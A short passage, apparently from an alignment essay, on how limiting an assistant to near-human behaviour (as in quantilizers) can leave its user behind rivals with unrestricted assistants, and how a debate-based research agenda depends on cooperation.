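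A developer who accepts a limit like this doesn't bind anyone else to it. An assistant that must stay close to what its user might have done will lose some contests, such as chess games, to an assistant without that limit. A user whose rival has an unrestricted assistant may therefore fall behind, even if her own assistant leaves her no worse off than she would be working alone. *an ai alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* proposes building quantilizers that are only slightly better than humans, and its plan requires people to cooperate.
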